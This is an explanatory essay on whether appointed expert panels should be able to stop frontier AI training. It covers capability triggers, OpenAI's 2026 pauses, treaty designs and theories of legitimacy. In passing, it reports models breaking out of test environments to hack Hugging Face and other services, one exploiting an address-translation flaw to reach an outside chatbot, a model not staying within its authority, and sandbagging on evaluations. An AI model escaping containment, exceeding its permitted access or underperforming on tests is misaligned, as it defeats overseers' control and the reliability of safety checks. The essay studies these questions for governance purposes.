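# Should unelected scientific experts be able to halt AI training?

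## What a capability-triggered halt is, and who orders halts today

A capability-triggered halt stops the training of an AI system once the system proves able to do something dangerous. People agree on the condition, called the halt trigger, beforehand. For example, the trigger might be that a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. Someone then has to decide whether a particular model has met the condition, and because the evidence is technical, the usual candidates are scientists, who would be appointed rather than elected. Several proposals for international AI treaties would give panels of such scientists some say over when training stops. At present the companies that train the models mostly decide, and in 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped its own training more than once.

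### What training is, and what a test can show

To train an AI model, a developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During RL the model often runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. "Frontier" training means training the most capable models of the day.

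A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring out its abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its written policy on dangerous capabilities, shows how this works. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators give it problems from five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including fixing failed laboratory procedures. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and pair it with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would do the same. Most of the tests run automatically, and OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that the model may have reached a threshold. Slower checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour, help confirm the result.

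Capability tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software has shown that it can. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt or tool, or the model may have underperformed because it was being tested, a possibility that OpenAI tracks as "sandbagging". OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do. A model that falls short of a threshold in spring may reach it in summer with the same weights and better software around it, which only another round of testing would reveal.

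### How a trigger differs from a cap or a moratorium

The main alternative to a trigger is a fixed cap on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations a training run may use. A developer can estimate that number before the run begins, and an inspector can check it without evaluating the model. But a cap is crude, because two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in what they can do. The European Union's AI Act sets a computing threshold but does not forbid runs above it. Instead, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train normally has extra duties. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, OpenAI contrasts such thresholds with its own policy, which does not depend on them.

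An unconditional moratorium goes further than a capability-triggered halt. It immediately stops all training above some level, whatever any test has found, until somebody ends it. People argue politically over whether to impose it and again over whether to lift it.

With a trigger, training continues until evidence of danger appears, so the hard decision comes partway through, when the company has already spent heavily and the evidence is new and probably disputed. Experts may well advise on where to set a cap or whether to declare a moratorium, but a trigger gives them an ongoing job, because someone has to keep reading test results as long as training continues. The three can also be combined. For example, a treaty might apply its triggers only to runs above a certain size, which would exempt small developers from the testing.

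### From a test result to a halt, and back

OpenAI's policy contains a halt trigger, and its cybersecurity clause is the one that came into play in 2026. The policy has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Under the policy, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

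Several steps come between a test and a halt. Evaluators first run the tests and report the results. Experts then make a finding about what the system can do or how dangerous it is. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, makes this finding. OpenAI lets the group weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so test scores alone don't determine the finding.

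The next step is the halt ruling, the decision that the trigger is met and training must stop. OpenAI's leadership makes this ruling by approving or rejecting a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee provides oversight. So even in a company that wrote its own trigger, the people who make the finding are formally separate from those who make the ruling.

Somebody then has to make sure that whoever is running the training obeys the order. For a company this is an engineering problem. Since August 2026 OpenAI has had a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI later built a "Control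 Room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, and it put the switch in shared infrastructure so that project teams don't have to build their own. A government or an international panel would find this much harder, because it would need access to the model, legal authority over the developer and a way to check that the chips had really stopped.

The last step is lifting the halt, which is easy to overlook when people talk about a "halt trigger." Someone has to specify what evidence would allow training to resume and who judges that evidence. A halt that nobody can lift is a moratorium, but if the halted company can lift it alone, the company can resume training whenever it likes.

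OpenAI has since moved towards stopping training by default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The documentation is modelled on the safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match those industries' rigour. Under a capability trigger, training continues unless someone finds danger, whereas under a safety-case rule it stops unless someone makes an adequate case for continuing. A person still has to read and judge that case.

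### Three questions inside one ruling

A halt ruling combines three judgments: what the system can do, how much risk is acceptable, and whether to stop.

What the system can do is a question of fact, and tests provide direct evidence about it, with the lopsidedness already described. How much risk is acceptable is a judgment that tests can't settle. OpenAI made part of that judgment in advance by defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its choice of thousands rather than hundreds of people was not an experimental result. A dangerous capability also doesn't always lead to harm. A model that could attack a power grid may be very likely or very unlikely to do so, depending on who has access to it and what safeguards are in place.

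Whether to stop also depends on factors such as what harm the delay would do, what rivals are doing, and whether a lesser measure would be enough. OpenAI's policy takes rivals into account. If the company can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguard requirements, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. A rival's release can therefore change how OpenAI responds to a dangerous capability, even though its own model is no more or less capable than before.

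A company can find that its model has a dangerous capability and still release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026. The company's researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker has started to fix, and to help write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. The Critical threshold describes this kind of ability, but defenders would also want to have it before attackers do. The finding left OpenAI free to conclude that a restricted release was the right response.

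Scientists can also disagree about the same news. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* gathered responses from several researchers, including three who welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight and saw real momentum for a slowdown. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point" and asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's would slow deployment while research continued, and said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. They disagreed about policy, and more testing of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not have resolved that.

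### Who orders halts today

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI immediately suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one workload at a time. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had done no RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold, while smaller runs continued so that the company could study the models' behaviour. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be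 Critical in cybersecurity.

It is hard to say that the written trigger caused this halt. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, but some Astra training continued in environments that met new security rules, while many other workloads waited. The largest run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, after the most visible part of the halt was over. In the company's defence, the clause requires a halt only until adequate safeguards have been specified, and OpenAI slowed down when it only suspected that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework that contains the trigger.

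A security breach, not a capability threshold, led to the September pause. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It restarted on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, along with a new rule that frontier training would have no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited access. The company will restore wider access when better safeguards justify it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company did not describe those safeguards,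 which leaves OpenAI to decide when they are good enough.

Outsiders are badly placed to judge such decisions. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collected online commenters' doubts about the August pause. Some asked what evidence anyone outside the company could examine. Others wondered whether companies might say "paused for safety" to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but an observer without access to the test results could not tell a safety pause from a failed run.

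In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the developer of the Claude models, removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In August, Axios reported that Anthropic said its commitment to safety had not changed and its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A company can drop a voluntary trigger whenever it wants, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

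On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four independent organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Their role is to produce findings. Two days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a safety review before each stage from research to public release, and said that its own Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the results.

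Governments have been less strict, at least in the United States, although the White House did push for limits on new Anthropic and OpenAI models in June, as Combs reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026). On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as voluntary. The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date. CNA's list of commitments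 does not include a power for the auditor to stop a training run.

The US government has its own technical staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, they had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Neither the accord nor OpenAI's published arrangements let outside scientists rule on a halt. The treaty proposals would, though the authority they would give scientists varies widely.

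## How much authority an expert panel could be given

A government that wants scientists involved in halting AI training can ask for their advice or delegate the decision to them. An official who receives advice still makes the decision and is free to ignore the advice. Delegation transfers the decision from elected or state authorities to another body, along with some discretion about how to make it. Discretion is part of the definition because, when a rule leaves no room for judgment, whoever wrote the rule made the decision and the person applying it only carries it out.

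Governments have delegated decisions about AI before, though to officials rather than scientists. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who review treaty proposals and make one of their own in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give two American examples. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the amount of computing power above which developers had to report their training runs, and let the Secretary of Commerce revise it. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have set an initial threshold and let a state agency change it.

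### Four levels

One way to judge a panel's authority is to ask what happens if politicians receive its finding and do nothing. The panel is only advising if training continues, but if training stops, the politicians have delegated at least part of the decision. How much they have delegated depends on what they can do when they disagree. Arrangements sorted this way fall into four levels of authority.

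| Level | What the experts issue | If politicians do nothing | If politicians disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment only | A report on capabilities or risks | Training continues | They ignore it |
| 2. Alert | A warning that an official must consider | Training continues | The official considers it and declines to act |
| 3. Reversible halt | A finding that stops training | Training stops | They override the finding |
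| 4. Final ruling | A halt ruling | Training stops | They have to change the law or treaty, or leave it |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the different degrees of authority that the United States has given expert panels on nuclear technology. In 1945, four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which in turn advised the President on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb. The physicists were not full members, and their recommendations were not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's weapons facilities, has more authority. The department must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have still more authority, because they write binding safety policy for reactors.

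The largest increase in an expert panel's authority comes when it can order a reversible halt instead of only issuing an alert. If an official is busy, undecided or under pressure from industry and does nothing, training continues after an alert but stays stopped after a halt, so the people who want to resume have to persuade officials to lift it. Experts have far less power if one minister can override the halt than if two-thirds of the member states must agree to do so.

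### Bodies that would advise or alert

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter proposing an international body for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set industry-wide standards for containment (the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment) and keep a registry of significant security incidents. BetaKit reports that the letter also proposes that every containment failure be reported to the body and eventually made public.

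"Regulator" is a strong word for the proposed body. None of the press reports mentions a power to stop a training run, and Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) reports that the letter gives the body no legal authority over laboratories. It therefore belongs at level 1 on halts, with the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. If governments made the containment standards compulsory, a developer who could not meet them might have to stop training, but the governments would be imposing that halt.

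The signatories' view of what went wrong helps explain why they asked for so little. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the year's break-ins "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger barriers could have prevented. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed it, compared the body's work to the study of air accidents, from which a whole industry learns. He added that countries could report incidents together without adopting the same regulations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models. That could give it power over what companies sell, though not clearly over what they train.

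The European Union's AI Act lets an expert body do slightly more than report. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the European Commission, to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the Act's more strictly regulated category of models with systemic risk. The panel must give reasons for the alert.

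The panel is at level 2 because the Commission may investigate after an alert, for instance by demanding documents or evaluating the model, but Article 90 does not oblige it to restrict anything. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Those remedies fit a product on the market better than a training run still under way. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, CNA reported. That would depend on the Commission acting promptly, since the scientists can't act in its place.

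### Bodies that could stop training

Scholefield and her co-authors would give the decision to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up to test advanced models. Under their treaty, the institutes would evaluate every model above a computing threshold at intervals during development. The abstract gives the network "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but in the recommendations the institutes would make the ruling and governments would carry it out. If the institutes determine that a model's risk is unacceptable, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". None of the listed provisions lets a government reject the ruling, which makes this level 4 on paper. The institutes would also set and revise the computing threshold. In a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil, which Scholefield and colleagues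 review, states would do this themselves, meeting at least once a year in Geneva.

It is unclear what would happen if an institute's tests were inconclusive. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows only if they determine that it does. The treaty would need to state whether training continues in the meantime. It is also unclear how a network of institutes would rule. The review suggests that institutes would probably have to accept one another's results, because an institute may get deep access only to models built in its own country. The American institute's finding on an American model might then be the only one that counted. Governments control this access. CNA reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had just lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's institute early access to their models.

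The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require prior approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited training by what the trained system can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict that beforehand.

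The agreement would be run by an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would take its own initiatives only by consensus. It would appoint the CTB's Director-General for four years and could recall them. If monitoring of an approved run turned up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the CTB could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged it safe to continue. Nobody would have to ratify the order, but under Article III, "Each member of the Executive Council has veto power over decisions by the CTB." That is a level 3 arrangement with an unusually easy override. Read literally, it would let either country cancel a pause on its own runs. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run in writing before it began, so each country could refuse a run at that stage.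 But prior approval is little help against a capability that first appears during training, which is what the pause power is for.

The rules on the computing thresholds are more intricate, and the answer to who may change them depends on the urgency.

- In an emergency, where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may change a threshold at once and without asking anyone. The change lasts thirty days. After that it lapses unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval.
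- Otherwise the CTB, through the Director-General, "proposes" changes under Article III. Article IV has the CTB "modify" the thresholds by the Article III process, and Article XIV describes such technical changes as the CTB's to make, subject to the Council's veto.

The text does not make clear whether, under the ordinary procedure, the CTB only proposes changes or makes them subject to a Council veto. If it only proposes them, a change that the Council ignores does not take effect, and the experts are advising. If it makes them subject to veto, the same change takes effect, and the Council has delegated the decision. On both readings, one Council member can block a change, but countries that join without a Council seat cannot. The Council may invite these countries to its discussions, and it must consider the amendments they recommend but need not adopt them.

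Hastings-Woodhouse designs a board for a different setting, in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The paper takes no view on whether the government should do so. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts legal authority to approve or forbid the training of a large model at a new computing threshold. At checkpoints, such as the end of the first phase of training, the technical teams would present a safety case, and work could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved. A minority of the experts could therefore hold up the project by withholding approval. The President could also order a halt, but could not overrule the board and restart the work. This is level 4, although the President would probably nominate the members and the Senate confirm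 them, as they do for the two nuclear bodies.

The board would have authority only over "technical safety". Hastings-Woodhouse wants that limit kept "as far as possible" but concedes that there is no bright line, because worry about a rival country could affect how much risk the board tolerates, even inadvertently. The board would also set the acceptable levels of risk itself. It would not decide what happens after a halt, such as whether to negotiate with the rival.

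The same design shows that authority can depend on how long a halt lasts. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a run at once. Within an hour or so they would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, and if the threat seemed credible the board would hear of it a few hours later. MIRI's thirty-day rule applies the same logic to thresholds. A short halt does little harm and may have to come quickly, so a designer can let people with no political mandate order one and reserve long halts for people who have a mandate. A single arrangement can then be at level 4 for an hour-long halt and at level 3 for a month-long one.

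### Agents and trustees

The levels describe what a ruling does, but not how free the people making it are to follow their own judgment. In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), an article about European institutions, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone distinguishes agents from trustees. An agent carries out the wishes of a principal, the person or body that delegated the power. The principal looks for an agent who shares its aims, watches the agent's work and corrects it when it strays. A trustee uses a delegated power on others' behalf but follows its own judgment, and the principal gives up the right to direct how that power is used.

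Majone linked agents and trustees to different reasons for delegating. Authorities use agents to save time and to draw on expertise they lack. They appoint trustees to make a long-term promise believable, because they expect to be tempted to break it. In the standard example, a government sincerely wants low inflation but may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so it lets a central bank that it can't instruct set them. Close supervision improves an agent's work but defeats the purpose of appointing a trustee.

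This gives states a way to choose a level of authority, provided they are honest about what worries them. If they fear that they won't understand the evidence, an agent is enough, and they can keep an override. If they fear that they will understand it and keep training anyway because a rival is close behind, they need a trustee, since an override would return the decision to the people tempted to continue. MIRI's technical body is an agent, because its head can be dismissed and its orders vetoed at any time. It could tell the United States and China something they did not know, but it couldn't hold either country to a promise that country had come to regret. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is much closer to a trustee. The safety institutes in Scholefield and her co-authors' treaty would have a trustee's powers, but they are public bodies, and the proposal doesn't protect their staff from dismissal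 or instruction by their own governments. A government could therefore dictate its institute's final ruling.

### A panel that only reports a number

A treaty could forbid its expert panel to make recommendations and still let the panel's estimates halt training. At each checkpoint, the panel would estimate the probability that continuing the run will lead to a catastrophe, and the treaty would require the run to stop whenever that estimate exceeded 5%. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team that would quantify the risk at each checkpoint but leave the board and others to decide what to do. The automatic stop resembles a policy that a group of leading researchers urged governments to adopt. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control* describes it as a policy under which strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability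 milestones.

There is a decent case that this panel only advises, because nobody asked it whether to stop. The states made that decision in advance when they chose the 5% line, debated what should happen above it and signed the treaty. The MIRI cap works the same way. An inspector who adds up the operations in a training run and gets more than 10^24 is not making a decision, because any competent colleague would get the same total.

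Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there are no well-established methods for forecasting the probability of catastrophe and that experts and professional forecasters disagree enormously about it. If five panel members' honest estimates are 1%, 3%, 4%, 8% and 20%, training continues if the panel uses the median, 4%, but stops if it uses the average, 7.2%. Unless the treaty specifies how to combine the estimates, the panel decides whether training stops when it picks a formula, and it knows what result each formula will give. Members also have a reason to shade their estimates down if they think a halt would be a disaster, or up if they want one. In a 1983 report on how federal agencies assess risk, the US National Research Council warned that blurring risk assessment with risk management can distort how people perceive the risk. The automatic clause blurs the two even though the panel's job description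 stays the same.

This panel therefore makes rulings, because training stops if the politicians do nothing and the experts have enough discretion to determine which side of the threshold the number falls on. The arrangement is at level 3 if the states can override the result and at level 4 if they can't, whatever the treaty calls the panel's output.

Most capability tests require more judgment than counting computing operations but less than guessing whether a model will cause a catastrophe. Two laboratories might get the same score on a hacking test, but someone has to choose the tests and decide how much a low score proves. A treaty could settle more of these choices in advance, which would return authority from the panel to the states. But the list of tests would quickly become outdated, and updating it would be another decision to delegate.

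The other remedy is to require an official to sign the halt order, instead of letting the number trigger a halt automatically. That would make the panel an adviser again, and the official could leave the order unsigned, which the automatic clause was meant to prevent.

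## What makes a halt ruling legitimate

Suppose a treaty body stops a training run that a company has spent a billion dollars on, and the company's engineers are sure the tests were flawed. The company may obey because it fears a penalty, or because it accepts that the body has the right to decide even when the body is wrong. A body with that right is legitimate. An expert panel could have the power to make final rulings without being legitimate.

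### The right to rule and the belief in it

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. Its officials must have good moral reasons for issuing orders, and the people who receive the orders must have moral reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. Polls can measure that belief, often called perceived legitimacy, but can't show whether it is true.

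A panel needs both the right to order a halt and people's belief that it has that right, because it has no police and depends on developers, chip suppliers and governments to cooperate. A public that admires a famous scientist might accept a halt from an unappointed committee, yet reject one from a body that its own parliament had set up with care. How much this belief matters is disputed. Bodansky's *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999) cites research by Tom Tyler suggesting that people obey more readily when they think an authority is legitimate, but also Alan Hyde's criticism of attempts to prove such a link.

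A legitimate ruling differs from good advice because it gives people a reason to comply whatever they think of its content. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to belonging to a club. A member who agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is pointless. This matters for halts because a developer will usually think a halt on its own training run is a mistake. If developers obeyed only the halts they agreed with, the panel would be merely an adviser, whatever powers the treaty gave it.

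Legality is only part of legitimacy. An order is legal if the body that issued it acted within the rules that give it power. Bodansky gives the example of a policewoman, who has a right to command only while she acts within her lawful authority. But a legislature could lawfully give a trade association of AI companies the power to issue halt rulings. Those rulings would be legal, yet people living with the risk could still reasonably deny that the association had any right to decide for them.

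A legitimate ruling can still be wrong. Two firms that take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to accept the result whether or not they think it is correct. If only correct rulings were binding, each side would have to decide the dispute for itself before it knew whether to obey, and the arbitrator would be useless.

### Input, output and throughput

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what citizens want, usually through elections, and output legitimacy when it deals well with their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to the people affected as they make the decision.

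An unelected panel starts with little input legitimacy. It can gain some if an elected legislature creates it, chooses its members and can abolish it. Its defenders are likely to appeal to its results instead, as the defenders of central banks do. But a central bank can publish an inflation target, and anyone can check whether prices met it. If a panel stops a dangerous run, the catastrophe does not happen, and nobody can prove that it would have. The losses from the halt, however, are visible at once. Researchers could study the halted model in isolation and show that it could write the attack code the panel feared. That would confirm the panel's finding about the model's abilities, but not its judgment that the risk was too high. A panel that never halts a run is also hard to judge by its results, because it will look competent until something goes badly wrong.

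This makes throughput more important. A halt panel could publish any results that are safe to publish, hear the developer, disclose its members' ties to rival companies and record dissents. Schmidt doubted that good process could make up for too little input or output legitimacy, though she thought bad process could damage both. If she is right, careful procedure would not make a panel without a mandate legitimate.

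Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that people who discuss AI governance concentrate on getting good outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They think governance must meet a minimum standard of democracy to be legitimate, and that much of the existing global governance of AI does not.

### Raz's test

In *Authority and Justification* (1985), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a test of authority that doesn't depend on voting. An authority is justified over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself what to do. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has reason to avoid the rocks, and he will probably avoid more of them by following the local pilot's instructions. The pilot's instructions then replace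 the captain's own judgment. If he only weighed them against his guesses, he would lose most of the benefit.

A halt panel could pass this test. Governments and AI companies already have reason not to cause mass casualties, and they might avoid it more reliably by obeying a good panel than by judging each training run themselves. Even a government that understands the evidence could do better by obeying, since a panel acting as a trustee could keep it to its promise. One bad ruling would not make the panel fail the test, which concerns how people fare by following the authority in general.

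Raz's test supports only limited authority, though. Skill at measuring what a model can do makes a panel worth following on that question, but does not show that the panel is better than anyone else at deciding how many deaths to risk for a faster cure for cancer. The test also applies person by person. A patient waiting for that cure and a healthy person living near a chemical plant have different reasons, so the panel might have authority over one and not the other. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, and whether a society accepts a catastrophic risk is a plausible example. David Estlund objects more generally that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to command.

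### Answering for a halt

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a halt panel, the forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court or a council of states.

The definition is deliberately narrow. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens contrasts this mechanism with accountability as a virtue, which people praise in officials who behave openly and responsibly. OpenAI showed some of that virtue in 2026 by explaining its pauses, but its published arrangements did not include the mechanism.

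It is hard to hold a panel accountable while protecting it from pressure. If ministers can dismiss its members for an unpopular halt, the panel will learn to avoid unpopular halts, but members who cannot be dismissed for anything are not accountable. One option is to penalise members for misconduct but not for their conclusions. A member who hid a conflict of interest or suppressed a test result could lose the post, while one who made an honest mistake would only have to explain it in public.

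The forum should also ask about runs the panel allowed. A company that loses six months to a mistaken halt knows it was harmed and can hire lawyers, but people endangered by a run the panel should have halted probably won't know until it's too late. A forum that only heard complaints would therefore push the panel towards leniency.

Who sits in the forum also matters. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors, and that this kind of accountability can entrench an institution's faults. They want outsiders to be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who holds the institution to account.

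Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Bovens's definition to grade six existing arrangements, including the nuclear safeguards that many people propose as a model for AI. The possible grades are strong, adequate, strained and failing. The legitimacy grade depends on whether an arrangement offers public justifications that the people subject to it could reasonably accept.

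| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | What weighed on the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring software in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Trade secrecy hides the method from defendants and courts |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong | Reviewable evidence, public advisory meetings, power to recall devices |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | An elected parliament passed it, but standards bodies fill in the norms and enforcement lags |
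| International nuclear safeguards | Adequate | Strong | States consented by treaty, and inspectors can measure material |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | No statute created it, but it publishes reports and faces parliamentary scrutiny |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Companies write the standards, test themselves and interpret the results |

These are one person's judgments of six cases, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses for other raters to test. The legitimacy grades also mix public justification, which is the stated question, with input, since the British institute's low grade rests largely on how ministers created it and changed its remit.

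Even so, Rost finds that legitimacy is under strain more consistently than the power to correct or shut down a system is. Rost suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works, whereas a public justification has to make sense to the people it binds. A halt may therefore be much easier to order than to justify to the public. The grades also bear on the proposal by Scholefield and her co-authors to let safety institutes stop training. If Britain's institute acquired that power tomorrow, it would be using it without statutory backing.

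### Halts that bind several countries

An international panel that orders a halt needs the right to bind a whole country. The traditional view is that this right comes from the country's consent. Besson notes in *Consenting to International Law* that lawyers still mostly treat international obligations as resting on consent, despite many arguments against the idea.

Bodansky distinguishes general consent, in which a state accepts a procedure for making decisions, from specific consent, in which it accepts a particular rule or result. For example, a state may accept a court's jurisdiction in advance, or agree only to let the court hear one dispute. A halt treaty would have to rely mainly on general consent. States would sign once, before anyone knew which models the panel would stop, and international law allows them to agree to be outvoted later. If every halt needed the specific consent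 of the state hosting the run, that state could block the halt by refusing.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy. Many governments do not answer to their people and violate their rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto over useful institutions. Consent appeals to small countries because it stops large ones from imposing rules on them, but Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

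Restricting the test to democratic states helps, but not enough for them. A weak democracy that would suffer badly by staying out of an institution hardly joins voluntarily. Officials in any large bureaucracy make many decisions that no voter authorised, and an international body adds more links to the chain. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners' interests. At the other extreme, Buchanan and Keohane think that a worldwide democracy is out of reach, since there is no global public that deliberates together. They settle on a demanding but achievable set of conditions:

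- Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights go on consenting to the institution. A few may refuse, but without this support people should presume that it is illegitimate.
- The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights.
- No feasible alternative would provide significantly greater benefits without excessive costs of changing over.
- It broadly keeps to its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims.
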